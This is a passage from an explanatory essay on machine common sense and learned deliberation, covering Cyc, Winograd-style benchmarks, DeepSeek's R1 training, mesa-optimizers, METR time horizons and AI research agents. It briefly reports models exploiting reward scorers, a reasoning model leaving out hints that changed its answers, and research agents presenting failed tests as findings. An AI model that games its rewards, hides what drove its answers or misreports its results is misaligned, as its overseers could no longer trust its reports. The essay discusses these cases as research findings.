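There are also far too many of these facts to list. Everyone knows that Mickey Mouse and Bullwinkle the Moose are different individuals, but in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate that a list of such facts about pairs of individuals would have more than $10^{20}$ entries. Rules about kinds of animal would be fewer, but 10,000 kinds would still need on the order of a hundred million rules like "no mouse is a moose". One general rule can replace them all: assume that two groups in the biological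 classification have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

General rules have exceptions, though. Even the rule that everyone has a mother older than they are must fail somewhere, because otherwise infinitely many people would already have lived.

### Forty years of writing it by hand

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense down. Its staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge, such as a sentence about somebody leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if the word were "roof" instead of "head". An employee would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as that animals have heads. Software suggested wider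 categories and flagged conflicts with earlier entries.

Cyc stores its knowledge in CycL, a logical language that can express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc answers the question of whether a father is smiling when he sees his daughter take her first step.

1. His daughter is his child, and people love their children.
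2. A first step is an important achievement.
3. People are happy when they learn that someone they love has achieved something important.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so he is probably smiling.

The deduction is valid, but its premises are only usually true, and Cyc's arguments often have a hundred steps, so small doubts can build up. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. For example, if Fred is Spanish, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in Vitoria, where Lenat and Marcus suppose most people speak Basque, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque.

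Cyc also divides its knowledge into contexts, about 10,000 of which have names. The statement that Jedi exist in its Star Wars context doesn't contradict the statement that they don't exist in its real-world context. Contexts also keep statements short, because a fact in the context for 2023 doesn't have to mention the year.

Lenat's team never found a fast general method of deduction for a language this expressive, so it wrote over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One works out in advance which places lie inside which others, so that Cyc can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat said that the team switched off the general theorem prover around 2013, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out. McCarthy had hoped that people could improve a program just by telling it things, but Cyc often needed new reasoning code as well as new facts to handle a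 new subject.

### Verdicts on Cyc

By 2023 the Cyc project had taken 2,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post, quotes an estimate of 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. These figures work out to roughly eight minutes of work and $7 per assertion.

Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for causes behind statistical links between mutations and diseases. It might trace a mutation through ten steps to a patient's brittle bones and predict along the way that her vitamin D would be slightly high. Researchers could then check that prediction against her records.

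Lenat thought that Cyc's knowledge, though broad and deep, was often not broad or deep enough, and that Cyc was worse than chatbots at understanding ordinary language. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's answers and generate billions of obvious truths to train it on, while the model could translate English into CycL. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the result looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as the thing that did the touching.

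The assessments from 2025 are harsher. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading and doing experiments. Liu concludes in *Cyc* that this never happened and that the system still shows no evidence of general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm, and suggests this may be because it was a closed system. Some researchers still want something like Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue for a new shared body of knowledge that many AI systems could use.

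Liu's verdict and Lenat's are compatible, since a system can be useful to a hospital without being generally intelligent. Cyc's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far it fell short. But Lenat himself chose learning by reading as the test, and four decades were long enough for a fair trial. The result is strong evidence against writing out common sense by hand, at least with the resources anyone is likely to commit.

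### A test with one changed word

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for common sense that any program could take, however it worked. He called its questions Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd from 1972. The best-known one is this pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

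Given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", the program has to say what "it" refers to. People see at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if "large" were changed to "small".

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why this seemed hard to fake. The two sentences in a pair differ by only one word, so a clue anywhere else points to the same answer both times and is wrong once. A program that always chose the nearest noun would get half the answers right. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus because "it was going so fast" would break this rule, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

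At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs got 58 per cent. After training on large amounts of text and on similar questions, one language model scored 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another scored 90.1 per cent by November. People score about 95 per cent.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, don't think this amounted to common sense. They cite three explanations from other researchers: lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and training text that already contained some of the knowledge and reasoning. The scoring was lenient because it treated each sentence separately. A program that ignores the changed word gets half the sentences right, but it would get no marks if each mark required correct answers to both sentences in a pair.

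The word associations left in the test can explain only a little of the score. Researchers found 37 sentences in which such associations reveal the answer, such as one where a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairing. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent. But the models may have used subtler clues, and their scores fell significantly when researchers changed the questions, training and scoring to deal with all three problems.

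### Clues that no single question reveals

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, one of the test's designers, managed about three an hour. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar questions, which they called WinoGrande. A question can look sound by itself and still share a pattern with thousands of others, so they also built a filter, which *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes:

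1. Use a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many very simple classifiers to guess the answers from these numbers, each on a random part of the data.
3. Discard questions that more than 75 per cent of the classifiers get right, starting with the easiest.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions.

The filter left 12,282 questions, little more than a quarter. This suggests that many of the removed questions contained patterns that a program could use without common-sense knowledge. But the numbers representing each question came from a language model, so they may also have captured some of the question's meaning. The filter could not distinguish questions that contained a clue from questions whose meaning the model had captured.

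According to *WinoWhat* (2025), people got 94 per cent of the WinoGrande questions right, the best model when the test was released got 79.1, and GPT-4 later got 87.5. Kocijan and colleagues object that many of the questions break Levesque's rules. Other tests have similar faults. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that models often choose the same answer even when irrelevant text replaces the scene.

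Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether high scores on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and two tests of social and physical common sense predict success on other tasks. They used 23 models, none of them among the most capable. The scores best predicted how well a model tracked false beliefs and physical events in stories, but were poor predictors of how well it recognised sarcasm or a speaker's feelings. If each test measured a separate skill, its scores should predict tasks of the same kind better than other tasks, but they seldom did.

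### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away and you want to wash your car, should you walk or drive? Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions with similar traps. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 when allowed to reason before answering, got 80.3 per cent right.

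On average, the eight models scored 40 per cent on questions like the car wash, 57 per cent on questions about what a speaker really wants, and 78 per cent on questions about whether an action would achieve a goal. These averages include two much older models. There are only five questions of each kind, and Tang reports ten attempts at each question, but the totals imply three. Every model failed the same three questions on every attempt. Tang had no human scores for comparison, so one can't tell whether those questions were hard for machines or just badly written.

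Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, compared models with people and added a check that BrainBench lacks. A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or just because it favours driving. They therefore also asked about cases without the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Their main test has 100 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair differ by a few words at most. The score is how often a model makes the cautious choice, such as driving, when it is necessary, minus how often it does so when it is unnecessary, so a model that always answers "drive" scores zero.

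| | Cautious choice when necessary | Cautious choice when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, and the other nine models did worse. The human score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the same people had largely agreed. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Most of the remaining errors on necessary precautions involved things that had to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

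### Knowledge or patterns

Tang argues that the models know a car must be at the car wash but fail to use this knowledge. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) supports that view. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when instructed to work through the problem in a set structure. The model also mentioned each time that the car had to be there, so it wasn't merely favouring driving. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one prompt and six of 20 for the other. The knowledge was available to the model, but irrelevant text could stop it from affecting the answer.

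Li and colleagues found evidence for pattern matching by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested seven models whose inner workings researchers can examine. If a model's answer were based on the need to have the car there, the distance would make no difference. But all seven leaned more towards driving as the distance grew, much as they did when the trip was to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted their answers towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh gave the right answer throughout, but only because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

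The two claims are compatible. In these seven models, the fact that a car must be present to be washed influenced the answer, but only as one consideration against the short distance, when it should have settled the question. A Cyc rule stating this fact would settle the question at any distance, if somebody had written the rule and the program found it in time.

A better test would combine these methods on situations invented after the models' training. A model's answer should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when the distance, the wording or the length of the prompt changes. A model that relied on surface patterns should fail some of these checks, while one that could apply its knowledge should pass nearly all. People should take the same test, because they also overlook obvious things when they are distracted. If a model made only the mistakes that people make, there would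 be no reason to deny that it has common sense.

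## Programs that learn to deliberate

Cyc's staff typed in common sense one statement at a time. Language models learned theirs in training, where people write only the learning procedure and the computer works out the rest. If deliberation can be learned the same way, nobody has to write out its steps.

### What a training program changes

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that it multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in miles by a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at 1. The first record is a two-mile trip that cost £6. The program predicts £2, so its squared error is $(2\theta-6)^2 = 16$. The slope of that error is $4(2\theta-6)$, or −16. Gradient descent then subtracts a small multiple of the slope:

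$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{dL}{d\theta}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $\eta$ is 0.05, $\theta$ becomes 1.8 and the next prediction is £3.60. After more steps on the same record, $\theta$ settles at 3, so the program has learned a price of £3 a mile that nobody typed in.

A language model has billions of parameters, and in its first stage of training it predicts the next token of a text. Its error is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 3 bits if that probability was one in eight, and 1 bit if it was one half. A method called backpropagation finds the slope of the error with respect to every parameter at once, and takes a few times as long as the prediction.

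If Cyc concluded that barns have heads, an employee could find the faulty statement and delete it. A network has no such entry to delete, because each sentence of the training text changes a great many parameters very slightly, and each parameter affects predictions about unrelated subjects. Although people wrote the meta level, they understand little about the object level. Engineers can print out every parameter, but they have to do experiments to find out what any of them does.

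### Sutton's argument and a reply

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that methods of this kind win in the long run. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know about a subject, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a general method that can use more of it overtakes the specialised one. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for instance, programs with hand-made knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more calculation.

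Sutton thought search and learning were the only methods that could use unlimited amounts of computing power. He also thought the contents of minds were too complex to build into programs, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had built robots without a central model, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that learning programs still depended on human design. For example, people designed the layout that lets networks trained to label photographs recognise a dog anywhere in the picture. He thought human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and collecting data, and that this effort should be counted.

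Sutton had mentioned that layout himself, so the two disagree mainly about how much it matters. The layout is a single assumption that covers every photograph, whereas Cyc needed tens of millions of assertions and still fell short, which favours Sutton. But his examples all come from fields where success is easy to recognise, such as winning a chess game or transcribing a recording correctly. His argument gives less reason to expect learning to succeed where nobody can score the results, and people still have to choose what to reward.

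### Learning to reason from right answers

People seldom write down the thoughts they reject, so there are few examples of deliberation for a network to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek did without them when it trained a model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published that September, describes the method:

1. A program puts a question with a known answer into a fixed template, which tells the model to reason first and answer afterwards.
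2. The model writes 16 responses. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A simple checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. It ignores the reasoning.
4. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
5. The program compares each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

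$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

6. Gradient descent makes the tokens in responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those in the others less probable, within limits that keep each change small.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer were right, it would score +3.9. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time.

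DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times, using 32 questions for each update and about 5.3 million responses in all. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average competitor's. Its responses grew steadily longer, though no reward depended on length, and they included more checks on earlier steps and more attempts at a different approach. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

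Other researchers soon questioned how much of this was new. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model DeepSeek had started from already wrote such second thoughts. They also found that the update rule, as first published, penalised long wrong answers less than short ones, which may explain part of the growth in length. Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many questions or more.

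If every question is equally hard and the model has a 15.6 per cent chance of success on each try, 16 independent tries will include at least one right answer 93 per cent of the time. Much of the training may therefore have made the model reliably produce reasoning that it could already produce occasionally. That is still optimisation, but it's weaker evidence that training can create new abilities.

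A response that tries one method, finds a contradiction and switches to another fits the definition of deliberation if the text affects the answer. The jump after DeepSeek raised the limit suggests it does. But the text can leave out things that affected the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. R1, the later version of DeepSeek's model, mentioned the hint in only 39 per cent of them.

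*Deliberation Everywhere* observes that a system that makes only one proposal at a time becomes part of a deliberator when something else picks the best of its outputs. In R1-Zero's training, the checker picked from 16 responses. The finished model also proposes and rejects some options itself within a single response. In 2022, Sourbut was still unsure whether any artificial system had learned to deliberate.

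DeepSeek's staff still chose the template, the questions, the rewards and the length limits. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in some responses, so for R1 they added thousands of worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate.

### Search inside a network

A network might also compare options without writing anything down, while calculating a single move or word. A trained network that does this using an objective it represents is a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues called a "mesa-optimizer" in 2019. They worried that its objective might differ from the one used in training. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching exits might learn to search for routes to green things if every exit in training is green.

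Skilled play doesn't prove that a network searches. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on 10 million chess games to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would score each legal move. The network plays the move with the highest predicted score, and no program explores what might follow. It still reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Stockfish had searched to produce the scores, so the network may have learned to recognise what search usually finds. It may also do some searching of its own, but its results alone don't show whether it does.

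That same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, with its outer search switched off. They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position and measured how much its choice of move changed. In many puzzles, the squares that mattered most included the one the player would move to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. A simple classifier could identify that later move from the internal numbers 92 per cent of the time. The network was evidently looking ahead, though the experiments don't show that it compared many lines of play.

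In the puzzle Sokoban, there is evidence of something closer to search. A player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure. From the agent's internal numbers, they could read a prediction, for each square, of which way it would move and push a box. These predictions formed plans that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When the researchers altered the numbers to represent a different plan, the agent tended to follow it.

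Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, also in 2025, traced much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network marks more promising routes with stronger signals, drops the weaker of two competing routes, and can backtrack from a dead end. This mechanism is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a learned optimiser. Unlike textbook search, it treats each box separately, and the network uses it only for Sokoban.

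Language models show something similar on a smaller scale. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", signals for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model wrote any of the second line. The model usually ended that line with "rabbit", but switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit".

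Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, did the same task without planning the rhyme. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) compared Qwen 3 models of different sizes and found that larger models did more of this sort of planning, but even they seldom planned far ahead. Long plans in today's language models probably depend mostly on the text the models write.

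### Selection with better mutations

Natural selection is slow partly because most mutations are harmful. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to propose better ones. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. AlphaEvolve then gives the language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it for an improved version. The system runs and scores each new version and keeps the good ones as parents for the next round.

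AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that, according to Google, recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

The language model has learned what programs usually look like, so its changes are far more likely to be worth testing than random edits. The archive lets improvements accumulate. But the scoring function has to run thousands of times without human judgment, and AlphaEvolve can't supply a scoring function for a problem that nobody knows how to score.

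### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models deliberate less well than they seem to. They tested models on progressively larger versions of four puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models used fewer tokens to reason, though they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help much.

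Alex Lawsen pointed out within days that the Apple team had counted some unsolvable puzzles as failures. One of the other puzzles involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also objected that a full list of moves for the Towers of Hanoi soon becomes too long to write. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves instead, they could write it.

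The objection about the river is correct. The objection about length explains only some of the failures, because models also failed at the Towers of Hanoi with ten disks, which needs 1,023 moves and would fit. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in July 2025. When the river crossings were solvable, models solved ones with over 100 pairs, but they still failed at the Towers of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they worked in stages.

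Writing the program is also an easier test than it looks, because textbooks contain the program. Still, a person who tried to recite a thousand moves without a mistake would probably fail too, and that wouldn't show that she couldn't think. The later system that made over a million correct moves used a cheap model with voting, so the weakness was in carrying out long plans unaided, and the Apple results are only weak evidence about whether a model can come up with a plan.

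### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, comes closer to testing that. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. Like Chollet's definition of intelligence, the test rewards efficient learning, so players score higher for taking fewer actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's model from September 2026. They differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

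| Harness | What carries over between requests | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect of the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

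With only its notes, Astra was in much the same position as the programmers in Ought's relay, who each had to work out what the previous one had been thinking. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score is the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because it treats every model the same way.

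Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize observed it turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it had invented, and using those rules to plan. This is strong evidence that a learned program can frame some problems for itself, an ability nobody managed to write into GPS. But the games are small and closed. In each one, the designer set the goal, and the game registers when the player reaches it.

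### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) it defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

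where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on half the 12-hour tasks and on 80 per cent of the three-hour ones.

The horizon has grown very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the interval is so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those took humans, and Opus 4.6 solved too many of them to show clearly where its limit lay. Cotra, who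 works at METR, had predicted in January that horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already thought that forecast was much too low.

The unit is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

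In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them all, none involves working with others, and few have penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since a model that couldn't finish a three-hour task of this kind would be unlikely to finish a more realistic one of the same length. But a model that can finish the first may still fail at the second.

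Figures from real work support a middle view. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents therefore had close to even odds of completing a task of about three hours, whereas in METR's tests a model from February had even odds on tasks of 12 hours.

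Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is widening and that forecasters should use real work instead of benchmarks. But the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the human times and its staff chose which tasks to hand over. A success rate that doubles in seven months is also not a sign of stagnation.

### Choosing what to work on

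Research is a hard test of deliberation because much of the work is deciding which question to pursue and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

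The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey before the experiments, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors nonetheless gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The logs show what went wrong. One agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. They asked AI reviewers for comments and received many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

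Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the problem is less likely to be specific to Opus 4.8. Both models are older than Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with stronger models.

The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks whose results a program could check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs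 useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Even where progress is easy to measure, good ideas can be scarce. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to speed up a version that was already very fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two agents cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The project's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. People found the task hard too, and the leading contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

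Checkable work may still be enough to speed up AI development considerably. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the figure. Nobody knows how much of AI research consists of improving a known score and how much depends on choosing the right question.

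Judgment may lag because it is harder to reward. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that a program can verify the answer to a maths problem, whereas people's preferences are subjective. Developers can train a second network to score the first, but the first may then learn to get higher scores without getting better. DeepSeek therefore avoided such scorers for reasoning questions. It used them for general questions only in the last 400 updates of R1's final stage, because the model started to exploit them if it trained with them for longer.

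Developers might get round this by using AI reviewers' verdicts as rewards, if the reviewers can recognise good research better than agents can produce it. The research study doesn't show whether they can. The agents' own reviewer turned down every draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To test the reviewers' judgement, Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some papers that deserve to be accepted.
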